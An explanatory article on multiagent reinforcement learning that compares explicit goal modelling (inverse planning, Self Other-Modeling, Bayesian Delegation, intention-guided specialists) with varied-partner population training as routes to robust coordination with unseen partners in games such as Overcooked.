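# Modelling other agents' goals as a source of robustness in multiagent reinforcement learning

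## What goal modelling and robustness mean in multiagent reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, known as an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more. In multiagent reinforcement learning, several agents act in the same environment, so each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Researchers have applied the method to Go, poker, robot teams and driving. These agents often perform very well with the agents they trained with but badly with others. One proposed remedy is goal modelling, in which an agent estimates what another agent is trying to achieve and takes the estimate into account when it acts. The hope is that knowing an unfamiliar agent's goal will help it cope with the unfamiliar way that agent pursues it. Testing this requires careful definitions of both a goal and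 coping.

### The setting

The cooking game Overcooked is a common test. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They carry onions to a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a plate and deliver the dish, and each delivery earns both of them the same reward. Researchers train and evaluate one cook, called the *ego agent*, and call the other its *partner*. In games where the players' interests conflict, the other player is called an *opponent*.

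The *state* of the kitchen is the position of both cooks plus the contents of every pot and counter. At each step both cooks choose an action at the same time, and the two choices together determine what happens next. Often a cook cannot see the whole state, which is called *partial observability*. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version of the game in which a cook may see only the squares around it. If the sign that shows the current recipe is out of view, the cook has to work out the recipe from what the other cook does.

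The general name for such a situation is a partially observable stochastic game. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2026) defines it with eight parts. Four are the sets of agents $\mathcal{N}$, possible states $\mathcal{S}$, joint actions $\mathcal{A}$ and possible observations $\mathcal{O}$. When the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$, the transition function $\mathcal{T}(s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state, and agent $i$ receives reward $R_i(s,a)$. Agent $i$ observes $Z_i(s)$ in state $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The same notation can describe a competitive game. In the paper's example, two agents race for food on an 11-by-11 grid, and neither can see through walls or beyond a set distance. An agent that reaches a piece of food alone earns one point, and agents that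 arrive together earn half a point each.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations and actions. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode, meaning one complete play of the game. If the ego agent follows policy $\pi$ and its partner follows policy $\rho$, the ego agent's expected return is

$$J(\pi,\rho)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

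with $r_t$ the ego agent's reward at step $t$ and $T$ the length of the episode. The policy that makes $J(\pi,\rho)$ as large as possible is the *best response* to $\rho$. Nothing guarantees that a best response to one partner is any good with another. A cook that only ever plates soup is half of an excellent team, until it meets a second cook that only ever plates soup.

### Why agents overfit to their training partners

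The easiest training partner to obtain is a copy of the agent itself. The weakness of this method, called *self-play*, is that the two copies can settle on any convention as long as both follow it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that must swerve to avoid each other. In self-play, each pair settles at random on left or right and never crashes, but robots from separate training runs crash half the time when paired. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, set out the general problem of building an agent that works well with a partner it has never met, with no further training. The usual test is *cross-play*, which pairs agents from independent training runs.

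Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues measured this effect before it had that name, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In a laser-tag game on a small map with almost nothing hidden, they found that an agent lost an average of 34.2% of its reward when it played with another agent that had trained separately under identical conditions.

Part of the loss comes from unfamiliar situations rather than conventions. Gessler and colleagues trained ten Overcooked agents in self-play and then paired them with one another. In a cramped kitchen with few good ways to play, the average score barely changed (259 with the training partner, 257 with the others). In a kitchen built around a long counter, it fell from 163 to 59. They then repeated the training but started episodes from situations that had come up when mismatched agents played together. The agents still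 trained only with themselves, yet their cross-play score in the long-counter kitchen rose to 140. Much of the original failure therefore came from agents landing in situations they had never seen, because a new partner walked a slightly different route or arrived a moment late. Goal modelling does little for this kind of failure, because an agent that knows its partner wants to make soup may still not know what to do when a plate is on a counter where it has never seen one.

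Training on extra starting situations was not enough for agents to coordinate with unfamiliar partners when the game required communication. On one such layout in OvercookedV2, agents trained this way scored 156 in self-play but −17 in cross-play.

Scores do not always collapse in cross-play. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote policies as computer code and revised them after trial games. On a layout where ordinary self-play agents fell from 172 to 36 in cross-play, the programs from four leading models scored between 174 and 197 when paired with programs from other runs of the same model. The models saw only self-play results, but their instructions were to coordinate with strangers. They also shared a background from earlier training on text, which Chirra and colleagues accept may have helped.

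### What an agent can model

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), the standard survey of the subject, defines a model as a function that takes some of the interaction so far and returns a prediction about the other agent. In the kitchen, the ego agent might predict its partner's *next action*, such as a step to the left. It might predict the partner's *whole policy*, meaning what the partner would do in any situation, often by working out which of several known types of cook the partner resembles. Or it might predict the partner's *goal*, such as getting an onion into the nearer pot.

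A goal is less specific than a policy, since many strategies serve the same goal. An estimate of a partner's goal can therefore stay correct when the partner takes an unfamiliar route to the pot. But the ego agent cannot predict that route from the goal alone, so it also needs an assumption about how agents pursue goals before it can get out of the way. Albrecht and Stone rate knowledge of goals and plans as extremely useful for planning far ahead, but warn that a list of possible plans may be incomplete. They raise a similar worry about types. An agent that weighs a fixed set of types against one another learns which fits best, and can become certain of that type even if it fits badly.

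An *explicit goal model* is a part of an agent that designers build or train to estimate another agent's goal. The policy takes this estimate as an input. Petran and Edelkamp's model outputs a map of the grid showing the probability that the opponent is heading for each square, and the policy network receives this map along with its view of walls and food. In Self Other-Modeling, an earlier method, the agent uses its own policy to infer the other agent's goal.

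An *implicit model* is information about the other agent that forms in a network's memory when the network is trained on task reward alone. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained Overcooked agents with an ordinary recurrent memory alongside partners whose speed varied at two kitchen jobs. A simple classifier could recover the current partner's speed at each job from the memory contents alone. This shows that the agents implicitly modelled their partners' abilities, but not that they modelled goals, because every partner had the same goal of making soup. Albrecht and Stone note that people can inspect an explicit model and reuse it with another planner, while an implicit one may fit more naturally with the agent's own decision-making.

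### Three measures of robustness

Suppose the ego agent trains with partners from a set $\Pi_{\text{train}}$ and then meets partners from a set $\Pi_{\text{test}}$, an arrangement that Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe as established practice. Here the two sets have no members in common, so every test partner is unseen. The plainest measure of robustness is the average return over the test set:

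$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{|\Pi_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{\rho\in\Pi_{\text{test}}}J(\pi,\rho)$$

The gap between training and test partners is

$$\Delta(\pi)=\frac{1}{|\Pi_{\text{train}}|}\sum_{\rho\in\Pi_{\text{train}}}J(\pi,\rho)-J_{\text{avg}}(\pi)$$

and the self-play scores above, less the cross-play scores, are the special case in which the only training partner is a copy. The worst-case return is

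$$J_{\min}(\pi)=\min_{\rho\in\Pi_{\text{test}}}J(\pi,\rho)$$

These can disagree about which of two agents is better. The returns below are invented.

| | Training partners (mean) | Unseen 1 | Unseen 2 | Unseen 3 | Unseen 4 | Average | Gap | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 200 | 190 | 180 | 170 | 20 | 140 | 60 | 20 |
| Agent B | 130 | 130 | 120 | 120 | 110 | 120 | 10 | 110 |

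Agent A has the higher average, but Agent B has the smaller gap and a much better worst case. Which one to deploy depends on how common partners like the fourth are. If the other three are equally likely, B earns more in expectation when partners like the fourth appear more than about 39% of the time.

The ranking of real agents can also reverse when their partners change. Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, compared a standard training algorithm with a learning rule produced by machine learning. In Overcooked, the standard algorithm had the higher self-play return, 18.49, but it averaged only 2.99 with ten held-out partners, while the learned rule averaged 9.96 with the same partners.

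The gap is the easiest of the three to misread. An agent that never moves may have a gap of zero. The gap can also be small because the test partners closely resemble the training partners. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25, Chirra and colleagues tested agents that had trained with a strong bonus for keeping their choices random. The agents scored 24.48 with themselves and 24.43 with agents from other runs of the same algorithm, but 4.41 with a bot that follows conventions human players use.

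Worst-case return has its own trouble, which is that a single hopeless partner can drag every agent to the same low figure. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, therefore also report worst-case regret, the largest shortfall from the best response to any partner in the set:

$$R_{\max}(\pi)=\max_{\rho\in\Pi_{\text{test}}}\left[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\rho)-J(\pi,\rho)\right]$$

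It matters whether a policy is trained for worst-case return or to limit regret. In a three-round prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does, the policy trained for worst-case return had the highest worst-case return against unseen players, 3.00. It achieved this largely by betraying everyone, so it lost the gains available from cooperative players, and its worst-case regret was 9.00. A policy trained to limit regret had an only slightly lower worst-case return, 2.78, and a regret of 4.35.

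### Four ways a partner can surprise

All of these measures depend on which partners are in the test set, and an "unseen" partner can be unfamiliar in several ways. A partner's policy can be treated as determined by a goal and a strategy for pursuing it.

The mildest surprise is *a known goal pursued with a new strategy*. Gessler and colleagues describe a person playing Overcooked with trained agents on the simplest layout. When the person leaves plates on several counters, the agents stand in corners or repeatedly pick up an onion and put it down, even though the person's goal is still to make soup.

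*A new goal* is harder, since the ego agent's hypotheses may not include it. Petran and Edelkamp trained their agent against an opponent that goes for food, then tested it against one that hunts the agent. A model that has learned to guess which food the opponent is after has no hypothesis that covers hunting the agent.

The partner can also *change during the episode*. Mon-Williams and colleagues swapped the partner halfway through for one with the opposite strengths. *CooT* (2025) tests a slower version, switching partners between episodes, and its agent needed 3.67 episodes on average to recover. Robustness here depends on how fast the agent drops an estimate that used to be right. *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) reports that a model designed to capture a partner's stable traits can make the agent slower to do this.

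The last kind is *behaviour chosen to exploit the ego agent*. Albrecht and Stone point out that a policy optimised strictly against a model of an opponent is open to exploitation wherever the model is wrong. Partners can also exploit the ego agent. In the collaborative games of *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026), each agent receives the shared reward minus a penalty for its own effort, so a partner may gain by leaving the work to the ego agent. Unlike in the other kinds, the partner's policy here depends on the ego agent's, so no set of test partners chosen in advance can fully represent it.

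### Three views

Researchers have three main approaches to partners like these. Some give the agent an explicit goal model, arguing that goals are fewer and more stable than strategies. Others train it with many varied partners and let adaptation emerge in its memory. A third group prepares it for the worst partner it might plausibly meet, whatever that partner wants. They disagree partly about whether a goal estimate adds anything that memory would not pick up unaided, whether its benefit comes from reading goals during play or from better training beforehand, and how much damage a goal model does when it omits the partner's true goal. The main question about the worst-case approach is what the agent gives up for robustness. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) found a trade-off between peak self-play return and worst-case robustness,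 whereas Qu and colleagues proved that in one class of collaborative games more caution raises the shared reward, though each agent generally has to put in more effort.

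## The case for an explicit model of the other agent's goal

One argument for modelling goals explicitly is that many different behaviours can serve the same goal. In a kitchen laid out as an open grid, a cook can take any of 70 shortest routes to a spot four squares across and four squares up, and far more routes if detours count. An agent that models its partners only by their strategies must have seen something like each route, or its network must generalise from the routes it has seen. If it instead infers the partner's goal, it only has to distinguish between the few places in the kitchen worth walking to.

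An agent's goal also tends to stay the same when its strategy changes. If a plate blocks the partner's usual route, an ego agent that knows the partner's goal can work out which route the partner would now plan, and so predict behaviour it has never seen. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) proposes a similar model of how people understand one another, in which they infer someone's goal and use it to predict how that person will act in a new situation or under new constraints. Babies seem to make such predictions too. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) reviews experiments in which infants between six and twelve months old expected a moving shape to take the most efficient path to its goal, including after the surroundings had changed.

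The argument depends on three conditions. The partner's real goal has to be among those the ego agent considers. The partner also has to pursue that goal in a way the ego agent can roughly reproduce, which usually means fairly efficiently. And different goals must lead to different behaviour while there is still time to respond. If both pots lie at the end of the same corridor, the ego agent can't tell which one the partner is heading for by watching it walk down the corridor.

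For a goal model to help, the best response must also depend mainly on the other agent's goal. A plate at the left pot is useful to a partner making soup there, whichever route the partner took. But goal inference cannot settle an arbitrary convention, such as which way two approaching robots should swerve.

Finally, *What's the Context?* (Masters and Vered, 2021) surveys the assumptions behind goal recognition, including whether the observed agent knows it is being watched and whether it is cooperative or adversarial. An opponent that knows it is being watched may walk towards the wrong pot on purpose.

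### Inverse planning

The standard way to infer a goal from behaviour is *Bayesian inverse planning*. It reverses planning, which works out actions from a goal, by working out which goals would explain the observed actions.

The ego agent starts with a set of possible goals $\mathcal{G}$ and a prior probability $P(g)$ for each goal $g$. For each goal, it solves the partner's planning problem to get a value $Q_g(s,a)$, the future reward the partner can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and keeps pursuing $g$. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues used in 2009, every step carries a penalty until the walker reaches the goal, so an action that shortens the remaining route has a higher value.

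The values become a likelihood, which is the probability of seeing each action if the partner's goal were $g$:

$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{\exp\left(\beta\,Q_g(s,a)\right)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\left(\beta\,Q_g(s,a')\right)}$$

The probability of an action is thus proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, where a higher $\beta$ means the ego agent assumes a more efficient partner. At $\beta=0$, all actions are equally likely under every goal, so the ego agent learns nothing from watching. When $\beta$ is very large, the ego agent expects its partner to almost always take the best available action, so a single action that is suboptimal for a goal can nearly rule that goal out.

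After watching the partner up to step $t$, the ego agent multiplies the prior by the likelihood of each action to get the posterior, its updated belief:

$$P(g\mid s_{0:t},a_{0:t})\;\propto\;P(g)\prod_{k=0}^{t}P(a_k\mid s_k,g)$$

It then chooses its own action $b$ to do well on average over the goals that remain plausible. If $U(b,g)$ is the return it expects from $b$ when the partner's goal is $g$, the best response is

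$$b^{*}=\arg\max_{b}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{G}}P(g\mid s_{0:t},a_{0:t})\,U(b,g)$$

None of this requires earlier experience with the partner. The ego agent computes the likelihood by planning in the current environment, so when something blocks the usual route, the values change and the ego agent expects the detour. People seem to reason similarly. Baker and colleagues showed 16 people a figure walking around a wall on its way to one of three goals. When the wall was solid, viewers thought two of the goals were about equally likely until the figure had passed the wall. When the wall had a gap, they soon doubted the goal straight through the gap, because a figure heading there would have taken the shortcut.

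### A two-goal example

Suppose the partner is heading for either pot A on the left or pot B on the right, and the ego agent assigns equal probability to each. A step left is worth 1 more to the partner than a step right under goal A, and 1 less under goal B. With $\beta=2$, the partner steps left with probability $e^{2}/(e^{2}+1)\approx 0.88$ if its goal is A and 0.12 if its goal is B.

Each left step therefore multiplies the odds on A by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. One left step raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.88, a second to 0.98 and a third to 0.998. If the partner then takes a step right, the probability falls only to 0.98, so one stray step barely changes the estimate.

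The ego agent gets a reward of 10 for helping with A if the partner's goal is A, and 0 if it is B. A safe action, such as fetching an onion that either pot could use, gives a reward of 6. If $p$ is the probability that the goal is A, the average reward for helping with A is $10p$, so the ego agent should help once $p$ exceeds 0.6. Here, a single left step by the partner is enough to raise $p$ above 0.6.

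That speed depends on $\beta$. With $\beta=0.2$, the ego agent must see three left steps before its probability for A passes 0.6. Setting $\beta$ too high can make it choose the wrong action, which is worse than inferring the goal slowly. If the partner is moving at random, an ego agent that assumes $\beta=2$ gives A a probability of 0.88 after one left step. It then helps with A for an average payoff of 5, when the safe action would have given 6.

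To estimate the value of goal inference with the same numbers, suppose helping with B is rewarded on the same terms. An agent that knows its partner's goal gets 10, while one that never watches its partner takes the safe action and gets 6, so inferring the goal can add up to 4 points. An agent that acts on the first observed step gets 8.8 on average. Waiting for a second step raises this only to 9.0, partly because the two steps sometimes suggest different goals and the agent falls back on the safe action. The agent should therefore not wait if waiting reduces its reward by more than about 0.2.

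### What counts as a goal

Inferring a goal helps predict new behaviour only if the model's assumptions about the form of goals are correct. In another experiment, Baker and colleagues had 23 people watch a figure walk to a marked spot up to four times. In some versions, the figure always passed through the same out-of-the-way square. The viewers then judged which of two routes the figure would take from a new starting point.

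A model that allowed for a subgoal along the way matched these judgements closely, with a correlation of 0.96. A model with one fixed goal always predicted the direct route, and its correlation was −0.03. A third model, which let the goal change at any time, had a correlation of only 0.54 because it treated the detour as a change of goal and predicted more such changes.

But when viewers of a different set of films judged where the figure had been heading at an earlier moment, the changing-goal model did best, scoring 0.95 against 0.57 and 0.58 for the other two. A simple rule based only on the most recent move scored 0.91, which suggests that full inverse planning adds little in some situations. All of these scores measure agreement with human judgement, not how often people or models would be right about a real partner. A designer who wants an agent to infer goals therefore also has to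 decide whether goals can change and whether they can contain subgoals. A poor choice can remove the ability to generalise that made modelling goals attractive.

### Self Other-Modeling

Inverse planning takes a lot of compute because the ego agent has to solve a planning problem for every goal, and it also requires a model of how the game works. In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) introduced Self Other-Modeling, which replaces the planner with the agent's own policy, which it already has from training.

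The agent's network takes in the state of the game, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other player's goal, and outputs a probability for each action. To model the other player, the agent runs the same network with the roles swapped. It enters the other player's position as its own and swaps the two goals, so the guess goes in the slot for its own goal. The output shows how likely the agent would have been to take the action it just saw if it had been in that position with the guessed goal.

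The agent then keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the guess to make the observed action more probable. It usually makes ten adjustments per step of the game. The guess starts evenly spread over all the goals, and the policy receives whichever goal currently scores highest. The agent's own policy replaces the $\exp(\beta Q)$ used in inverse planning, and a single best guess replaces the posterior. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates the weights after each episode.

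Raileanu and colleagues compared the method with four other agents. The *true-goal agent* is given the other player's real goal, so its score indicates the most that inferring the goal could help. The second agent has no model of the other player. The third trains its policy network to also predict the other player's next action. The fourth uses a separate network to predict the other player's actions and feeds that network's memory to its policy.

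In the coin game, two partners move around an 8-by-8 grid with 12 coins in three colours. Each has a secret colour and gets ten moves. Their shared reward is the sum of the squared numbers of coins collected in their two colours, minus the squared number collected in the third. Once a player knows its partner's colour, it should therefore collect that colour as readily as its own. Self Other-Modeling scored higher than every agent except the one given its partner's true goal. The three agents without a goal estimate collected their partner's colour no more often than the third colour, which lowered their reward, even though two of them predicted the partner's next action correctly about half the time.

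In the competitive recipe game, each player needs three items for a secret recipe, and the grid holds only enough for one player to finish. Self Other-Modeling won about 75 to 80% of games against the agents without a goal estimate, which won about 15 to 20%. It lost to the true-goal agent by a wide margin, so better inference could still have improved its results considerably.

In the door game, a player can reach its goal only while its partner stands on the switch for the right one of five doors. The partner has to ignore its own goal and work out which door the other player needs. Self Other-Modeling did only slightly better here than the agents that predicted actions, which Raileanu and colleagues attribute partly to late inference. Across the three games, the agent's guess settled on the right goal in about 60 to 80% of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, 80% of these correct guesses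 settled within the first five steps. They took longer to settle in the door game, which lasts at most 22 steps. The agents also had to learn both roles before they could use their own policies to infer the goal of a partner in the other role.

These experiments show that estimating the other player's goal can raise an agent's return, but they provide little evidence about robustness. The players trained together, and the agent infers the other player's goal by working out which goal would have led it to act the same way. This works best when the other player has learned similar habits. Raileanu and colleagues left play with new agents at test time to future work.

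### Acting to reveal the goal sooner

How soon the ego agent infers the other agent's goal depends partly on where it looks. If it watches a stretch of floor where both goals require the same steps, the two likelihoods are equal and the odds don't change, however long it watches. Moving to a better vantage point can therefore speed up inference more than improving the model would.

*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an observer that has one motion sensor and knows of two possible destinations. A sensor on the shared part of the route will very probably go off, but that gives almost no information about the destination. A sensor past the fork, on the way to one destination, is informative even if it doesn't go off, because that suggests the agent is heading for the other destination.

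Their observer keeps a joint belief about the hidden walker's position and goal. It updates this belief when it sees the walker or looks at a square and finds it empty. If $b_t(g)$ is the probability the observer gives to goal $g$ at step $t$, the observer's reward for looking is $\sum_g b_t(g)^2$. With two goals, this is 0.5 when the belief is split evenly and 0.82 when it is split 0.9 to 0.1, so the observer earns more reward by moving to places that will make its belief about the goal more certain.

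In the tests, a walker headed for one of three candidate goals. It followed a private map of costs, so its route often looked inefficient. The observer could see at most a 5-by-5 patch in front of it. The table covers 50 tasks at each distance on a 20-by-20 grid and gives the share in which the observer's final belief in the true goal was above 0.5.

| Observer | Walker starts 3 squares away | 5 squares | 10 squares |
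|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 28% | 16% | 12% |
| Searches for the walker, then follows it | 54% | 24% | 16% |
| Joint belief, moves towards the walker's likeliest position | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Joint belief, plans ahead with tree search | 86% | 60% | 30% |

Observers using the joint belief also identified the goal sooner. With the walker 10 squares away, the observer that simply moved towards the walker's most likely position identified the true goal with an average of 22% of the episode left, against 8% for the observer that searched and followed, counting failures as zero. The tree search did best when the walker started nearby but fell well behind when it started far away. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the search did not look far enough ahead, as it reached an average depth of only four steps on the large grids.

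This is a promising way to address late inference, but the observer in these tests has no other work to do, whereas an ego agent has to take time from its own task to watch its partner. In the door game, each step reduces both players' reward by 0.1 and success adds 3, so a three-step detour to watch the partner is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by roughly 10 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the walker ignores the observer. In a small kitchen, an ego agent that moves to get a better view may block its partner and change the behaviour it is trying to interpret.

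### Bayesian Delegation

*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested goal inference with unfamiliar partners. Its method, *Bayesian Delegation*, applies inverse planning to a version of Overcooked with several recipes. Every cook knows the recipe but not who is doing which sub-task, a short-lived goal such as chopping the tomato or plating the lettuce.

With two cooks and two sub-tasks there are four possible allocations, two in which the cooks split the sub-tasks and two in which they both work on the same one. The prior gives zero probability to any allocation that includes a sub-task nobody can start yet, and it favours sub-tasks that the cooks can finish quickly. After each step, the agent updates its belief using the $\exp(\beta Q)$ likelihood of every cook's action, then acts on the most probable allocation. In the two-pot example, this shortcut would make the ego agent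 help with A as soon as the probability of A passed 0.5, although the safe action has a higher expected reward until that probability reaches 0.6.

If the chosen allocation gives the cooks different sub-tasks, the agent plans its own sub-task around a simple forecast of the other cook's movements. If they share a sub-task, the agent plans as though a single controller moved both cooks, then carries out its own part of the plan. This lets two cooks on opposite sides of a counter pass food across it without having agreed to do so.

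Wang and colleagues compared Bayesian Delegation with four other agents in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe, with 20 runs of each. One updates its beliefs but starts with all allocations equally likely. Another starts with the same informed prior as Bayesian Delegation but never updates it. The "divide and conquer" agent assumes that cooks never share a sub-task, and the greedy agent ignores what others are doing. The table shows the average number of steps that pairs of cooks needed (lower is better).

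| Ego agent | With a greedy partner | With a divide-and-conquer partner |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 58.9 | 59.1 |
| Uniform prior, updates | 60.7 | 59.9 |
| Informed prior, never updates | 63.3 | 60.4 |
| Divide and conquer | 70.6 | 71.6 |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 70.6 |

Bayesian Delegation needed an average of 48.25 steps across all partners of other types, while the other agents needed between 48.84 and 63.40. The average slightly understates its lead over the two weakest agents, because it was paired with both of them, while each of them was paired with only one weak partner.

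Most of the difference, however, is between agents that can represent shared work and agents that cannot. Comparing Bayesian Delegation with an agent that has the same prior but never updates it isolates what watching the partner adds. Updating saved 4.4 steps with the greedy partner and 1.3 with the divide-and-conquer partner, and each of these averages has a standard error of about 1.6 steps. When agents played with copies of themselves, the prior mattered much more than updating. Bayesian Delegation took 35.3 steps, the agent that never updated took 37.6, and the agent that updated from a uniform prior took 50.4. Much of the benefit therefore came from knowing which jobs were sensible, which an agent can work out from the kitchen without watching its partner.

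Inference helped more in harder cases. Cooks can make a salad in three different orders. When a counter completely divided the kitchen, neither cook could finish alone, so they had to settle on the same order. Agents that never updated their beliefs could recover from a mismatch only by luck. The gap between Bayesian Delegation and the agent that never updated grew from 2.3 steps with two cooks to 6.8 with three.

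The partners in this study were unfamiliar only in a limited sense, because they all used the same planning method and list of sub-tasks, so their behaviour was close to what the likelihood model predicted. No agent trained by deep reinforcement learning took part, because the standard methods that Wang and colleagues tried never learned a full recipe within their computing budget. Bayesian Delegation was not tested with human partners either. Instead, 45 people watched scenes of two cooks and judged what each was doing, and Bayesian Delegation's beliefs matched their judgements better than the other four agents' beliefs did.

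### Choosing a specialist by reading intentions

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) compares a goal model with the obvious learned alternative, a single policy trained to do well with a whole pool of partners. Ni and colleagues suspected that such a policy learns a compromise that works moderately well with every partner, so they trained several specialist policies and used predictions of the partner's intentions to choose between them.

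They first trained ten pairs of Overcooked agents. Each agent received random extra rewards for events such as picking up a plate or putting an onion in the pot, which gave it its own habits. They then measured how similar two pairs were by swapping members. If pair $A$ consists of agents $A_1$ and $A_2$, and pair $B$ of $B_1$ and $B_2$, their similarity is

$$s(A,B)=\frac{J(A_1,B_2)+J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2)+J(B_1,B_2)}$$

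where $J$ is again the expected return. If the original pairs score 200 and 160 and each mixed pair scores 90, the similarity is 0.5. A clustering algorithm sorted the pairs into groups that worked well together, and each group got a specialist policy trained as a best response to it.

Each group also got a network that predicts the partner's intention, meaning its next high-level action, such as taking an onion from a particular pile. There were 44 of these. One more network learned from all the groups. During play, the agent compares each group's predictions with those of the general network and adds up the differences since the episode began. The specialist for the closest group takes control. The agent repeats this choice at every step, so it can switch specialists as evidence accumulates.

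The test used seven kitchens and ten new partners, trained separately with different random rewards. The method matched or beat the single policy in six kitchens with the whole kitchen in view, and in all seven with restricted sight. Its average was also higher than those of two other ways of choosing a policy for the partner, one of which used Bayesian updating to pick a specialist. In the hardest kitchen, Ni and colleagues varied the pool from 5 to 75 training agents and tested with 25 new partners. Both methods improved with a larger pool, but the specialists improved more.

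This is better evidence than the earlier studies offer, since the partners were learned agents that the ego agent had never encountered. Choosing specialists without the intention predictions, or skipping the clustering, lowered the average score, so having several policies does not explain the whole gain. Extra training might explain some of it. Ni and colleagues list one budget of 40 million steps for a best-response policy, which would give the three specialists together three times as much training as the single policy they beat.

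It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from modelling goals. The average score was only a little lower when the networks predicted the six basic moves and button presses instead of high-level actions. Every partner was also still trying to deliver soup, so the study tested partners with new habits but a familiar goal, which is where goal models should do well. It did not test partners with new goals.

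The most recent study, *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), gave an agent an explicit model of where its partner is and what it will do next, but not of the partner's goal. The main test was a cooking game in which each cook sees only a 7-by-7 window, so the partner is often out of sight. Paired with 12 partners that were new to it, the agent had the highest average score in all four kitchens, and 66 human players scored more with it than with two rival agents. When the researchers blanked the model's signal during play, scores fell, most of all with the partners that spent the most time out of sight.

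They also changed how they generated the agent's simulated training partners, so that those partners behaved more distinctly. In the most open kitchen, the baseline agent scored 163. Adding only the partner model raised the score to 183, and improving only the training partners raised it to 182. Doing both raised it to 249, a gain more than twice the sum of the two separate gains. This result comes from one kitchen, but it suggests that a partner model helps much more when the agent has had varied partners to learn from.

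## The case for varied training partners and memory without a goal model

An agent with memory may not need a hand-built goal model. If the best action depends on who the partner is, an agent that works this out earns more reward, so training on reward alone should teach it to do so. On this view, a hand-built model mostly adds assumptions that may be wrong, such as a fixed list of goals or a fixed level of efficiency in pursuing them.

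The argument has a precise form. Suppose the ego agent trains equally often with each of $n$ partners $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_n$, and its policy can depend on the whole history of the episode. Training then aims to maximise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\pi,\rho_i)$$

If both cooks can see the whole kitchen, the policy that scores highest on this average acts as though it had computed

$$P(\rho_i\mid s_{0:t},a_{0:t})\;\propto\;\prod_{k=0}^{t}\rho_i(a_k\mid s_k)$$

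from the partner's actions $a_k$, and then chosen the best action given those probabilities. (For simplicity, the formula assumes that partners react only to the current state.) The update has the same shape as inverse planning, with whole partners in place of goals, but nobody has to write down the likelihood. The network only needs a memory that leads to the same actions.

In the earlier two-pot example, a partner moving at random could mislead an agent that assumed its partner was purposeful. If the agent instead trains with a pool in which three in four partners move at random, one left step raises the probability of pot A only to 0.595. Helping with A becomes worthwhile at 0.6, so training favours the safe action. The agent thus learns how far to trust a step without anyone choosing $\beta$. It could also learn things that a goal model leaves out, such as how fast a partner works or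 which way it swerves.

However, this reasoning applies only to partners in the training pool, and only if training finds the best policy. We can't infer from it how the network will respond to a new partner. And if one way of playing suits every partner in the pool, the agent has no reason to tell them apart, so the choice of training partners matters a great deal.

### Building a population

The usual method is to train a population of partners, freeze it, and then train the ego agent as a best response to the whole population. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simple version called Fictitious Co-Play. The researchers trained 32 Overcooked agents in self-play, varying only the random seed that set each network's starting weights, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They also kept three copies of each agent,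 one from before training, one from when it reached half its final reward, and one from the end of training. The ego agent, which had a recurrent memory, therefore trained with unskilled partners as well as skilled ones.

The table shows the average number of soups delivered per episode with partners from outside the pool.

| Partner | Pool with earlier copies | Final copies only | Final copies only, varied network designs |
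|---|---|---|---|
| Model that imitates human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Adding less skilled partners made a large difference. Varying the network designs helped only when the pool had no earlier copies. The result with untrained agents is the least surprising, because the full pool contained agents of the same kind.

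Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people play with the agents. The participants preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner, and their teams delivered more soups with it than with any rival agent, including one trained with a model of human play. People often stood still, which agents trained in self-play had rarely experienced. People also used both pots about equally, as did the Fictitious Co-Play agent, while the rivals strongly favoured one.

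These results show that the pool of training partners matters, but they don't show that the agent identifies its partner. A cook that stays out of the way and uses whichever pot is free could do well with both novices and experts without telling them apart.

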